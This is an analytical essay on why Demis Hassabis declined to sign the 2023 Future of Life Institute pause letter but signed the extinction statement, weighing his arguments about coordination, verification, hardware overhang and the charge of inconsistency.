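# Demis Hassabis and the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development

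## The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher and a co-founder of DeepMind, one of the few laboratories that build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter (the pause letter) calling on AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement (the extinction statement) ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis signed the statement but not the letter, and critics have called the two decisions inconsistent.

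According to a biography in The Next Web, Hassabis was a child chess prodigy who co-created the video game *Theme Park* at 17 and later took degrees in computer science and cognitive neuroscience. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. The rival lab OpenAI set off a race when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 April 2023, four weeks after the date on the pause letter, Google merged DeepMind with its in-house research group, Google Brain, and made Hassabis chief executive of the merged lab, a post he held until August 2026. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind. In a note to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published on the day of the merger, Hassabis wrote that they needed "to work with greater speed".

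### The terms of the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and reached the news a week later. It called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

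During those months the labs and independent experts would write a common set of safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted developers to help policymakers set up public oversight of AI, including dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

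The letter did not ask for a halt to all AI development. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that companies could keep offering the systems already on the market and continue other research, and that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors". It suggests using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for a system's power, so that a pause might cover every run above some threshold, but it gives no figure. OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took either, so another lab could not have known for certain which of its own runs the pause would cover.

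The case for the letter rests on a collective action problem. The heads of the labs had admitted that the technology carried serious risks. As evidence, the letter's footnotes cite two interviews, one with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and one from January 2023 in which Hassabis urged caution. If each lab would rather go slower but would lose ground by slowing down alone, all of them keep racing. The Future of Life Institute thought the labs were in this position. In its view, they "themselves would like a pause, but might feel competitive pressure" to continue, and a public commitment by all of them at once would remove that pressure. So the institute was asking for a coordinated pause, in which all leading developers, and the countries they work in, stop or slow down together, rather than a unilateral pause, in which only some labs stop.

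The Future of Life Institute had some grounds for thinking a pause feasible. Very few companies could train at that scale. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and the institute replied, "That point is now." There was also a precedent in biology, where scientists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA over safety fears. At the Asilomar conference of 1975 they agreed which experiments to prohibit and how to conduct the rest, and the field went on to make enormous progress. The precedent is somewhat weaker than it appears, because the biologists of the early 1970s were mostly not in a commercial race like the one between AI labs in 2023.

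An obvious worry was that other countries would use the pause to catch up. The institute answered that six months was too short for that, and that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable. But its staff conceded in the same FAQ that the governance measures they hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause long enough for those measures would have required the countries that were behind to stop as well. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who is the institute's president, addressed this harder version of the objection in an interview with Albergotti in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023). He called the US-China problem "overhyped", arguing that Beijing had cracked down on its own technology companies more than Washington had, and that the Communist Party had every reason to fear a Chinese company that built a superintelligence.

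### Who signed and who declined

By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures. The best-known signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, both of whom the institute had consulted on the draft. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. One chief executive from the industry, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, signed as well, but his company was known for its image generators and had no serious rival to GPT-4.

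The early list was unreliable. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, reported that Altman's name had appeared on it and then disappeared, and that TIME could not confirm that every signature was genuine. The institute later acknowledged that somebody had maliciously added false names before it tightened its checks. Perrigo found no OpenAI employees on the list but at least four from Google, three of them at DeepMind. Three DeepMind researchers, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, are still among the prominent signatories on the corrected list of 5 May. Krakovna's signature is unsurprising because she co-founded the institute, but the other two show that support inside the lab went beyond her. Neither Hassabis nor his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg is among the prominent signatories.

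Altman gave his reasons at an MIT event on 13 April. Fox News reported that he agreed with parts of the letter and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months on safety work between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing the model, but he did not think the letter was "the optimal way to address it". According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he complained that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". This is fair because the letter set no threshold, but OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had taken to train and was better placed than anyone to supply that detail. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the start-up Cohere, was blunter, and Fortune (2023) quoted him calling the pause "not plausibly implementable" and the debate about extinction an absurd use of the public's attention.

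Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superhuman AI for about twenty years, declined to sign for the opposite reason. He expected superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone on Earth. He respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and a limit on training computation that would fall over the years. He wanted states to enforce it, with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. He and the institute agreed on the underlying problem, which was that many researchers who feared a catastrophe kept going because they could not stop everyone else.

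Altman thought the letter was badly aimed, and Yudkowsky thought it was timid. One can infer very little from a missing signature alone about how seriously someone, including Hassabis, took the risk.

### Pichai's answer

Hassabis worked under Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, who responded to the letter on the podcast *Hard Fork* on 31 March 2023. When the hosts asked why he could not email his engineers to tell them to stop, he replied, as quoted by Mollman in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (2023), "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no way to pause effectively "without getting governments involved". He thought the spirit of the letter was good and agreed that AI needed regulation, but he did not endorse a moratorium.

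Pichai was answering a question about a unilateral pause, which the institute had not requested. The two sides were closer on a coordinated pause than the headlines suggested, since the letter also gave governments a role. But the institute wanted the labs to commit first and governments to step in if that failed, whereas Pichai would not commit without governments and did not ask them for a halt either.

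Krakovna, Kenton and Kumar signed as researchers supporting an appeal. Hassabis ran one of the few labs to which the institute had addressed it, so readers would have taken his signature as a promise that DeepMind would stop. Within days of the letter's appearance, Pichai, the head of DeepMind's parent company, publicly declined to make that promise. Hassabis could not have delivered a pause on his own authority, but he could still have signed in a personal capacity, or signed and said that he would press for a pause inside Google. Nothing in Pichai's remarks suggests that Hassabis wanted to sign and could not.

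A pause would also have had a definite downside for Google. At its developer conference in May 2023, Google (2023) announced that Google DeepMind's next foundation model, Gemini, was "still in training". Altman, by contrast, had said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, and on 16 May he told a US Senate hearing that it had no plans to start within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). If Gemini counted as more powerful than GPT-4, which nobody could settle without a threshold, a six-month halt from March would have burdened Hassabis's lab more than OpenAI, which had started the race.

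### The extinction statement

The second appeal, the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, came on 30 May 2023. It reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the chief executives of three leading labs, Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Altman and Hassabis in its opening sentence, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner.

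Besides Hassabis, the signatories of the extinction statement included Legg, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at the parent company. The DeepMind employees who had signed the pause letter ten weeks earlier were research scientists. Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Hinton had held back from criticising any company while Google employed him, but had since left. Musk and Wozniak did not sign the new statement, and neither did anyone from Meta. Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both texts.

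Signatories of the pause letter asked named kinds of organisation to stop a particular activity immediately for a minimum period, with government action if they refused. Those who signed the extinction statement affirmed only that the risk is real enough to deserve priority. They did not say who should prioritise it or what anyone should do about it, so signing neither committed them to slower training nor ruled it out. The Center for AI Safety later drew the same distinction, describing its own text as an attempt to establish a consensus about risk, in contrast to the institute's call for a pause.

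The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Courthouse News that he wanted a coalition of scientists who might not agree on which risks were most likely or how to prevent them, and he worried that people would object to small details in a longer text. The center said it wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared that concern. Meyer explained the turnout less charitably, arguing that the lack of detail appealed to the heads of the labs because it avoided "any concrete actions that could limit the A.I. leaders' future options". The two explanations are compatible, because a sentence that people can sign despite disagreeing about remedies is also one that a chief executive can sign without giving up any freedom of action.

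### Six months after the letter

The six months ended on 22 September 2023, and no major lab had paused. By then the letter had more than 30,000 signatures. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* described work on advanced AI as "still charging ahead". In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, accused AI companies of acknowledging the potential need for a pause while being "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" it might happen.

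Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. He had mainly wanted to make it respectable to ask whether development should slow down, since people had kept quiet for fear of being called Luddites. By that measure he counted the letter a success. By then the US Senate had held hearings, the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, and the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have alarmed legislators without it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who had signed, complained that there had been a lot of talk and no new laws. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organisers had been "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

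Aguirre had moved from calling for a six-month pause to the looser goal of "slowing down". He now put his hopes in the AI safety summit that the British government was to host in November, and he thought it "absolutely critical" that China play a leading role there.

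## Why Hassabis refused to sign the pause letter

Hassabis does not appear to have commented publicly on the pause letter in 2023. The fullest account of his reasons is in chapter 18 of *The Infinity Machine*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of him. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours.

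What Hassabis said in 2023 fits the account he later gave Mallaby fairly well, though the later reasons may be tidier than the ones he had at the time, since by 2026 he knew that no major lab had paused in 2023. *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’* (Bove, 2023) covered a conference on 2 May at which Hassabis saw no reason for progress to slow and thought it might speed up. The article described the letter but reported no opinion of it from Hassabis. In *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle*, a July interview for The Verge, Patel asked him about the extinction statement but not the letter. Hassabis said international agreement on safeguards would be "by far the best state", though he did not know how likely it was. He also worried about individuals misusing openly available models. He raised both concerns again with Mallaby.

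Hassabis says he refused to sign the letter. Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at ‘a pivotal moment in human history’* (2023), an account of a talk in Toronto, wrongly says that he co-signed it.

### Too short to help, too long to be safe

Mallaby writes that Hassabis objected to the letter "fiercely", and that Amodei and Altman also declined to sign. Hassabis's first reason was that "a six-month moratorium doesn't help". He said only the people who signed would have stopped, which was no use because the whole world had to stop, including China. He also asked who would have monitored a pause.

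He then argued that a pause could have made things worse. He asked Mallaby to imagine a ten-year moratorium. AI would advance more slowly, but chips and data centres would keep improving, and by the end a gifted programmer in his parents' garage would have a home computer as powerful as a data centre. Hassabis already called the existing race "insane", but it at least had only a few leading actors, who all knew each other. He thought the race after a moratorium would be far worse, because "you'd be beholden to random actors".

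Together, these arguments imply that a short pause would be useless and that a pause long enough to matter would be dangerous. Mallaby thinks Hassabis had a point, and he treats Yudkowsky's refusal to sign as indirect support. That is only half right, because Yudkowsky wanted a far longer halt and so entirely rejected the claim that a long pause would be dangerous.

The letter's six months was also a minimum, and a pause could have lasted much longer without reaching ten years. The obvious test of the dilemma is therefore a pause of one to three years, which Hassabis didn't address in his remarks to Mallaby.

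### Whether the others would have stopped

The point about signatories is correct as a criticism of a unilateral pause. Tegmark, the letter's organiser, agreed, telling The Guardian (2023) in September that no company could pause alone. But the letter had asked for a coordinated pause, so Hassabis was restating one of its conditions when he said that everyone had to stop. Like Pichai, he doubted that anyone could meet that condition.

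The argument is partly circular as a reason not to sign. Hardly anyone on the list ran a lab that could train a system beyond GPT-4, because the people who ran such labs had declined to sign. If Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all signed, "just people who signed" would have covered a large share of frontier AI development. None of them could count on the others, which is the collective action problem again. A conditional promise to stop if the other leading labs stopped would have partly solved this.

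China's participation mattered more the longer the pause lasted. If the institute was right that nobody could catch up in six months, a short pause did not need China to take part, but a pause of several years clearly did. Hassabis did not distinguish between the two when he said that the whole world had to stop.

The comments under Nora Belrose's September 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* include an exchange that bears on whether the whole world could have agreed to a longer pause. A sceptic offered to bet that nobody could name a powerful, profitable or military technology that the world had effectively banned in the last 150 years. A supporter of a moratorium named CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, and human cloning. CFCs are the better example, since industry depended on them and had to switch to more expensive substitutes. But substitutes existed, and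 no government thought that its rivals would gain a decisive military advantage by cheating, whereas many governments do think something like that about AI.

Hassabis's later statements suggest that he accepts a pause in principle but doubts that it is politically feasible. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that rules on AI work only if most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder to reach, citing climate policy as a bad sign. This reading covers only his first set of reasons, though. The ten-year example is an objection even to a moratorium that everyone obeys, so his disagreement with the letter's supporters about long pauses is not only about feasibility.

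### Who would have monitored it

In the spring of 2023, nobody could monitor a worldwide pause. The letter named no verifier, and no government had a system for tracking large training runs. The moratorium supporter who argued with Belrose conceded that an immediate, temporary pause was not possible to monitor, "much less enforce". He wanted governments to start tracking computing power first and negotiate the moratorium afterwards.

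Monitoring seems possible in principle because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in very large buildings with an enormous electricity supply. Another commenter on Belrose's essay suggested listing every site with more than 10,000 top-end chips and finding unlisted sites by their heat or power use.

Researchers have since worked this out in much more detail. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, described six largely independent ways for states to check one another's compliance. Some rely on security features inside the chips or on devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development, but that nobody had yet built or stress-tested some of the technology. Scher and Thiergart (2025),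 in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly found that many of the ideal technical tools were not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres could often replace them.

Hassabis was right about a global pause starting in March 2023, because six months would have run out before anyone had agreed on an inspection regime. His objection is weaker against a pause among a handful of Western labs. Hundreds of employees know roughly what their lab is training, and three DeepMind researchers had publicly signed the letter. A lab that had publicly promised to pause would have struggled to hide a training run for long.

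The same objection now applies to his own proposal. In July 2026, he called for an American body that could coordinate a slowdown across the industry, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the study on verification mechanisms, doubted that such a body could verify or enforce a slowdown, in remarks reproduced in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*.

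### The programmer in the garage

The ten-year example is a version of the hardware overhang argument. A hardware overhang is computing power that builds up while something limits AI training and that developers can use all at once when the limit ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* gives the clearest general statement of the argument. Suppose a policy stops all progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years and then ends completely. Chips improve in the meantime, so developers can immediately train systems with far more computation than before, and capabilities grow extremely fast, or jump. This speed is harmful because safety researchers get less time with each generation of advanced models and society has less time to adjust.

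The size of the overhang would depend on the length of the pause and how fast computing power per dollar grew. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2×10^25 arithmetic operations. If a good home graphics card sustains 10^14 operations a second, it would need 2×10^11 seconds, or about 6,300 years, to repeat that training. Epoch AI's studies of graphics chips suggest that computing power per dollar doubles roughly every 2 to 2.5 years. Over a pause of *t* years, it would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time. The calculations here and below are the author's own.

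| Length of pause | Growth in computing power per dollar | Time for one home card to repeat GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6,300 years |
| 6 months | 1.15 to 1.19 times | 5,300 to 5,500 years |
| 2 years | 1.7 to 2 times | 3,200 to 3,600 years |
| 5 years | 4 to 5.7 times | 1,100 to 1,600 years |
| 10 years | 16 to 32 times | 200 to 400 years |

With hardware improvements alone, the programmer in the garage would have to wait 25 to 32 years for a card that could train a model like GPT-4 in one year. Even that estimate is optimistic, because a single card lacks the memory to train a model of that size. The table also shows that a short pause creates little overhang. A six-month pause adds 15 to 19 percent to what a given budget can buy, and a two-year pause at most doubles it.

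Better algorithms change the answer a lot. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. To cut 200 to 400 years to one year, the programmer needs algorithms that are 200 to 400 times more efficient, which would take a little over three years at that pace. Spread over the whole decade, the same gain requires an improvement of only 1.7 to 1.8 times a year, about a third of the estimated pace when measured in doublings.

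Hassabis's example works if algorithms keep improving at even a third of their recent speed, and fails if the moratorium slows them well below that. The letter left research outside the largest training runs free to continue, which helps his argument. But some algorithmic gains probably depend on experiments at a scale that a moratorium would forbid, and it is unclear how well gains measured on large models carry over to a single graphics card in a garage.

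A more basic problem with the garage argument is that chips and algorithms would improve at least as fast without a moratorium, so the same programmer would get at least as good a machine. A moratorium would, however, keep the leaders roughly where they were while everyone else gained on them. This seems like the better version of Hassabis's argument, and it does not depend on a lone programmer. If a training run costs $100 million at the start of the decade, cheaper hardware alone would bring it down to between $3 million and $6 million by the end. A great many companies could afford that, and they would all be starting from about the same place when the moratorium ended.

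### Whether a pause would slow the hardware too

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 essay, gives the best reply. A pause on large training runs would reduce demand for nearly everything that goes into frontier AI, including chips, chip factories, research, supporting software and people entering the field. If a pause slows all of these bottlenecks, developers cannot catch up right away to where they would have been without it, because they still have to work through many of the same steps in the same order. The essay also separates the claim that an overhang makes a pause less useful from the much stronger claim that it makes a pause harmful. The stronger claim is true only if the rebound outweighs the delay, and one should not assume that it does.

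A reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* objected that Nvidia would keep releasing better chips during a pause, and estimated that after three years a given investment could buy 64 times as much computing power. That is far too high, since the factor would be 2.3 to 2.8 at the pace Epoch AI reports. But the reader was right that chips would keep improving, because people would still buy them for games and for running existing AI models. The kind of pause the institute proposed would probably have slowed the construction of giant training clusters considerably, but the improvement of individual chips only a little.

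Nobody knows how fast capabilities would rebound after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple models. In one, a lab that resumes training catches up with the curve it would have followed anyway. In the other, it continues at the old rate from where it stopped, so a one-year pause delays it by a full year. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but Hassabis's example depends on something close to the first model. AI Impacts also looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found none. This is some evidence against him, although few other inputs have improved as quickly as computer chips.

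The effect of a pause also depends on how it ends. Hassabis imagined the world exiting the moratorium with nothing in its place. The supporter of a moratorium in the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire* agreed that stopping and then removing all limits would make a sudden jump more likely, but objected that nobody was advocating this. The institute wanted new rules to follow the pause, and Yudkowsky proposed a ceiling on computation that would keep falling so that better algorithms would not defeat it. A gradual exit would release much of the overhang slowly, but it would also need the lasting international enforcement that Hassabis thought unattainable, so for long pauses his two sets of reasons support each other.

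Altman had also used the overhang argument in 2023, as a reason for OpenAI to move quickly. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this an excuse and points out that Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware. That criticism applies less well to Hassabis, who used the argument to oppose a moratorium, not to justify speed. Another point on the page does affect his argument. When a lab finishes training a large model, the chips it used become free to run a great many copies of that model, so some overhang arises even without a pause.

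### What a pause would do for safety

Hassabis also asked Mallaby how a moratorium would advance safety, which he said was the aim. The letter proposed developing common safety protocols during the pause, but how much anyone would have learned while writing them depends on whether safety research needs increasingly capable models to work on.

Belrose thought a pause would bring back the "winter" safety research went through before 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI system to experiment with and produced mostly theory, much of which she considers misleading. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, arguing on their site that nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably care about what its designers want, and that building more systems sooner does not solve that. Belrose's history is a good reason to worry about a ten-year freeze. It is a much weaker argument against a pause of six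 months or two years in 2023, when researchers already had GPT-4 and still understood very little of how it worked.

Even if Belrose's premise is right, the time safety researchers lose depends on how long the rebound lasts. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* supposes that the most valuable safety work happens in the last couple of years before AI surpasses humans. In that case, researchers would lose a lot of time only if developers used up the overhang within a few months, or a year at most. The essay argues that this is unlikely, because so many of the inputs would have slowed down together.

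### The few who know each other

Hassabis also argued, more hopefully, that a small group of leaders who knew one another could manage the race better than a larger group of strangers. The field's history gives this argument limited support. In 2015 DeepMind arranged a private meeting on AI safety at Musk's headquarters in California, partly to keep potential rivals on its side. Musk listened to the presentations and then joined Altman in founding OpenAI as a competitor. The leaders of the main labs still knew one another in 2023, during a race that Hassabis himself has described as insane.

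The group has also grown. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Hassabis as saying that his lab was "only one actor in this now", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese labs. He still wanted more international cooperation on safety but thought it very hard given current geopolitics. Three years without a moratorium had therefore weakened the condition his hope depended on, though far less than the ten-year moratorium in his example would have.

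## The charge of inconsistency and the replies to it

Some of Hassabis's critics think a man who believes AI could cause extinction should not be building it, or should at least support a pause. Others think lab heads who blame the AI race are helping to drive it. Still others distrust the warnings because they invite rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Critics who want him to act on his fear assume it is sincere, while those who accuse him of exploiting it mostly do not, so the two groups can't both be right about his motives.

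### Warning of extinction and building AI anyway

In July 2023, Patel asked Hassabis about the tension between signing a warning about AI and Google's need to win in the market. Hassabis agreed, calling it "a creative tension", and said that Google wanted to be "bold and responsible". That phrase is mostly a slogan, and it leaves open what Google would do when the bold course and the responsible one differed.

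Hassabis told Patel that AGI within a decade would not surprise him, but that the systems of 2023 were nowhere near posing a danger of extinction. He wanted to use the next five or ten years for research, above all on better tests of what frontier models can do. On that view, a pause in 2023 would have come too early to be much use. In October, The Guardian's *The great debate* (2023) quoted him as saying that he was obviously not a pessimist, "otherwise I wouldn't be working on it", though he was not among those who saw nothing to worry about either.

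Campaigners have wanted more than this. PauseAI, a group that seeks a halt to frontier development, has protested for years in King's Cross, London, where Google DeepMind has its offices. In *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*, Foot traces those protests to a demonstration by two men in 2023. In February 2026 more than 300 people marched through the area, and PauseAI (2026) said the marchers wanted the chief executives of the leading labs to support a pause publicly. Hunger strikers outside the Google DeepMind office in September 2025 had asked Hassabis for a narrower public promise, to halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. That condition addresses his complaint that only the signatories would have stopped, but not his worry about a hardware overhang.

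Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the bluntest version of the charge, but he aimed it at Amodei. The Decoder quoted him as writing that Amodei "is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'". LeCun saw only two explanations: either Amodei was dishonest or corrupt, or he believed only he was enlightened enough to be trusted with AI. But someone could also believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI could be catastrophic, that others will build it anyway, and that the outcome is a little safer with his own lab near the front. Working on AGI would be consistent with those beliefs.

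Hassabis told Mallaby that he had "thought long and hard" before signing the extinction statement. He would have liked an extra sentence on the benefits of AI, but he signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk. He said nobody knew the probability or the timescale, but the probability was not zero. He added that the statement would have been unnecessary if people like LeCun had not been saying there was nothing to worry about.

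This account is better documented than the one Hassabis gave of the pause letter. He told The Guardian in October 2023 that he would have added a line about medicine and science, and he told Patel in July that he did not think extinction was likely but wanted people to consider it.

Hassabis's description of LeCun is roughly fair. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported that LeCun called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun's remark came two weeks after the extinction statement, so it can't have prompted Hassabis to sign, but it shows that Hassabis was describing a real opponent. LeCun did see a danger that a few companies would control AI. He also said he knew that safe and controllable systems were possible.

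Hassabis agreed that there might be a safe way to build AI, but he objected to LeCun's confidence. Nobody yet knew what the safe way was, and even if LeCun found it, nothing would stop half the world from building AI the wrong way. Both are good objections, but they also apply to Google DeepMind, which does not know the safe way either and cannot stop other labs from being careless by being careful itself.

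Still, whether Hassabis should stop depends on how much stopping would change the risk, not just on how large the risk is. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of extinction is 10 percent with Google DeepMind in the race. If it would be 11 percent without the lab, because less careful companies would lead, he should carry on. If it would be 9 percent, because everyone would feel less hurried, then carrying on adds one percentage point. In a world of eight billion people, that is an expected loss of 80 million lives, which only enormous benefits could outweigh. Two people can therefore agree that the risk is 10 percent and disagree about whether he should stop.

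The critics therefore still have to show that a pause would lower the risk, and by enough to justify losing or delaying the benefits of AI. If they are asking Hassabis to act alone, they also have to show that his decision would affect what other labs do. He rejected the first claim when he told Mallaby that a moratorium could have made things worse. He may have been mistaken, but that belief does not contradict the extinction statement.

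The critics have a stronger argument when they start from his uncertainty. If he has "no idea" what the probability is, he can hardly be confident that his lab is lowering it. He also told Mallaby that he expected things to go well "as long as we have the time to do it properly". Anyone who thinks safety depends on having enough time has a reason to want more of it, and should explain why they are competing hard in the meantime.

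### Blaming the race while competing in it

Tegmark told The Guardian in September 2023 that the world was "witnessing a race to the bottom that must be stopped". Slashdot's *Humanity At Risk From AI 'Race To the Bottom'* repeats the remark and his call for safety standards that would turn it into a race to the top.

Tegmark accepted that no company could pause alone, but one could conclude more harshly that every leader who cites the race as a reason to hurry gives the others the same reason. Hassabis's interview with Patel is some evidence for this, since a rival reading it would not have thought there was time to spare. Hassabis said that he was "an incredibly competitive person" and that his researchers wanted to be first, though responsibly. He also thought that merging DeepMind with Google Brain might bring faster breakthroughs.

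Hassabis's best defence is that he could do more for safety from inside Google than by opposing it. According to Mallaby, DeepMind's founders had tried to negotiate safeguards with Google that would be "trustless", meaning they would work even if the two sides did not trust each other. Hassabis came to think this was a mistake, because a governance board probably would not do the right thing in a crisis, and a charter written years in advance would probably set the wrong limits. The negotiations also made trust harder to build, because they implied that Google could not be trusted.

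Hassabis decided to work more closely with Google. This would give him a say when safety questions came up, and he would earn trust by succeeding together with Google's people. He described the change as a move "from idealist to realist".

The argument that Hassabis can do more as an insider has some merit. The three DeepMind researchers who signed the pause letter had no power to decide what the lab trained, whereas Hassabis had a large say in it. His influence is hard to check from outside, because a release he delayed or a use he blocked would rarely make the news. But if a board would fail in a crisis, as he objects, a trusted executive might fail too. His superiors can also overrule or move him.

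The visible record is mixed. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google on conditions that were supposed to rule out military uses. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at the lab, resigned in 2026 after, by his account, trying and failing to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for nearly anything, including autonomous weapons. Hassabis either objected unsuccessfully or did not use his position to object.

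In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) describes the change in the context of delayed models, departing researchers and growing pressure from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup* suggests that internal ethical conflicts and pressure to speed up products may have led to it. His new role could give him influence over more of Alphabet, but he no longer runs the lab day to day, and that was where his bargain with Google had given him the most control.

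Hassabis's signature on the pause letter would not have stopped Google, because Pichai had already declined to commit to a pause. It would also have set Hassabis publicly against his superior about three weeks before Google put him in charge of the merged lab. If influence depends on trust, that was a bad time to risk losing it. But this reasoning can excuse silence on almost any occasion, since there may always be a more important one later.

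Hassabis's account of the extinction statement, however, suggests that his signature on the pause letter could have mattered. He told Mallaby that the statement had worked because of the names on it. Afterwards, anyone who heard that LeCun saw no need for a safety debate could reply that Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Hassabis thought it was worth having. By the same logic, a signature from the head of a leading lab could have made it much more respectable to talk about slowing down, which Tegmark told Albergotti was his main aim. Altman and Amodei would also have had less reason to assume that nobody else would stop.

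Hassabis can consistently answer that he thought a moratorium was a bad idea and did not want to lend it credibility. If that was his reason, whether he was right to refuse to sign depends on whether he was right about the pause, not on the pressure of the AI race or his position inside Google.

### Warnings as a way to shut out rivals

On 29 October 2023, three days before the British government's AI safety summit, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "doing massive corporate lobbying". In the post, which DailyAI reproduced, he said they were attempting regulatory capture, in which companies turn the rules meant to restrain them into protection from competitors. He feared governments would regulate open-source AI out of existence and leave a few companies in California and China in control. He accused Hinton and Bengio instead of giving ammunition to those lobbying for a ban on open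 research.

Andrew Ng, a former leader of Google Brain, said at about the same time that Big Tech was exaggerating the risk of extinction. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) described this as an apparent attack on Hassabis and Altman. LeCun had a commercial interest too, since Meta released its Llama models openly and stood to lose if open releases were restricted.

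Hassabis replied on 31 October in a CNBC interview carried in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He denied seeking regulatory capture and said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He worried about near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, and about people repurposing AI for bad ends. His longer-term worry was whether anyone could control AGI and give it goals it would keep. He wanted the discussion to start well before the danger arrived rather than "on the eve" of it.

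The history supports him on motive. He met Legg at a lecture on AI safety before they founded DeepMind in 2010, and DeepMind held its private safety meeting in 2015, when there was still hardly any AI regulation to capture. His request in October 2023 was also mild. Milmo (2023), in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, reported that he thought oversight could start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. That panel assesses research and cannot license or ban anything, so a similar body for AI would hardly have burdened a start-up. The charge has more force against the standards body he proposed in 2026. According to Axios, he discussed that proposal with the Trump administration and other lab leaders before announcing it.

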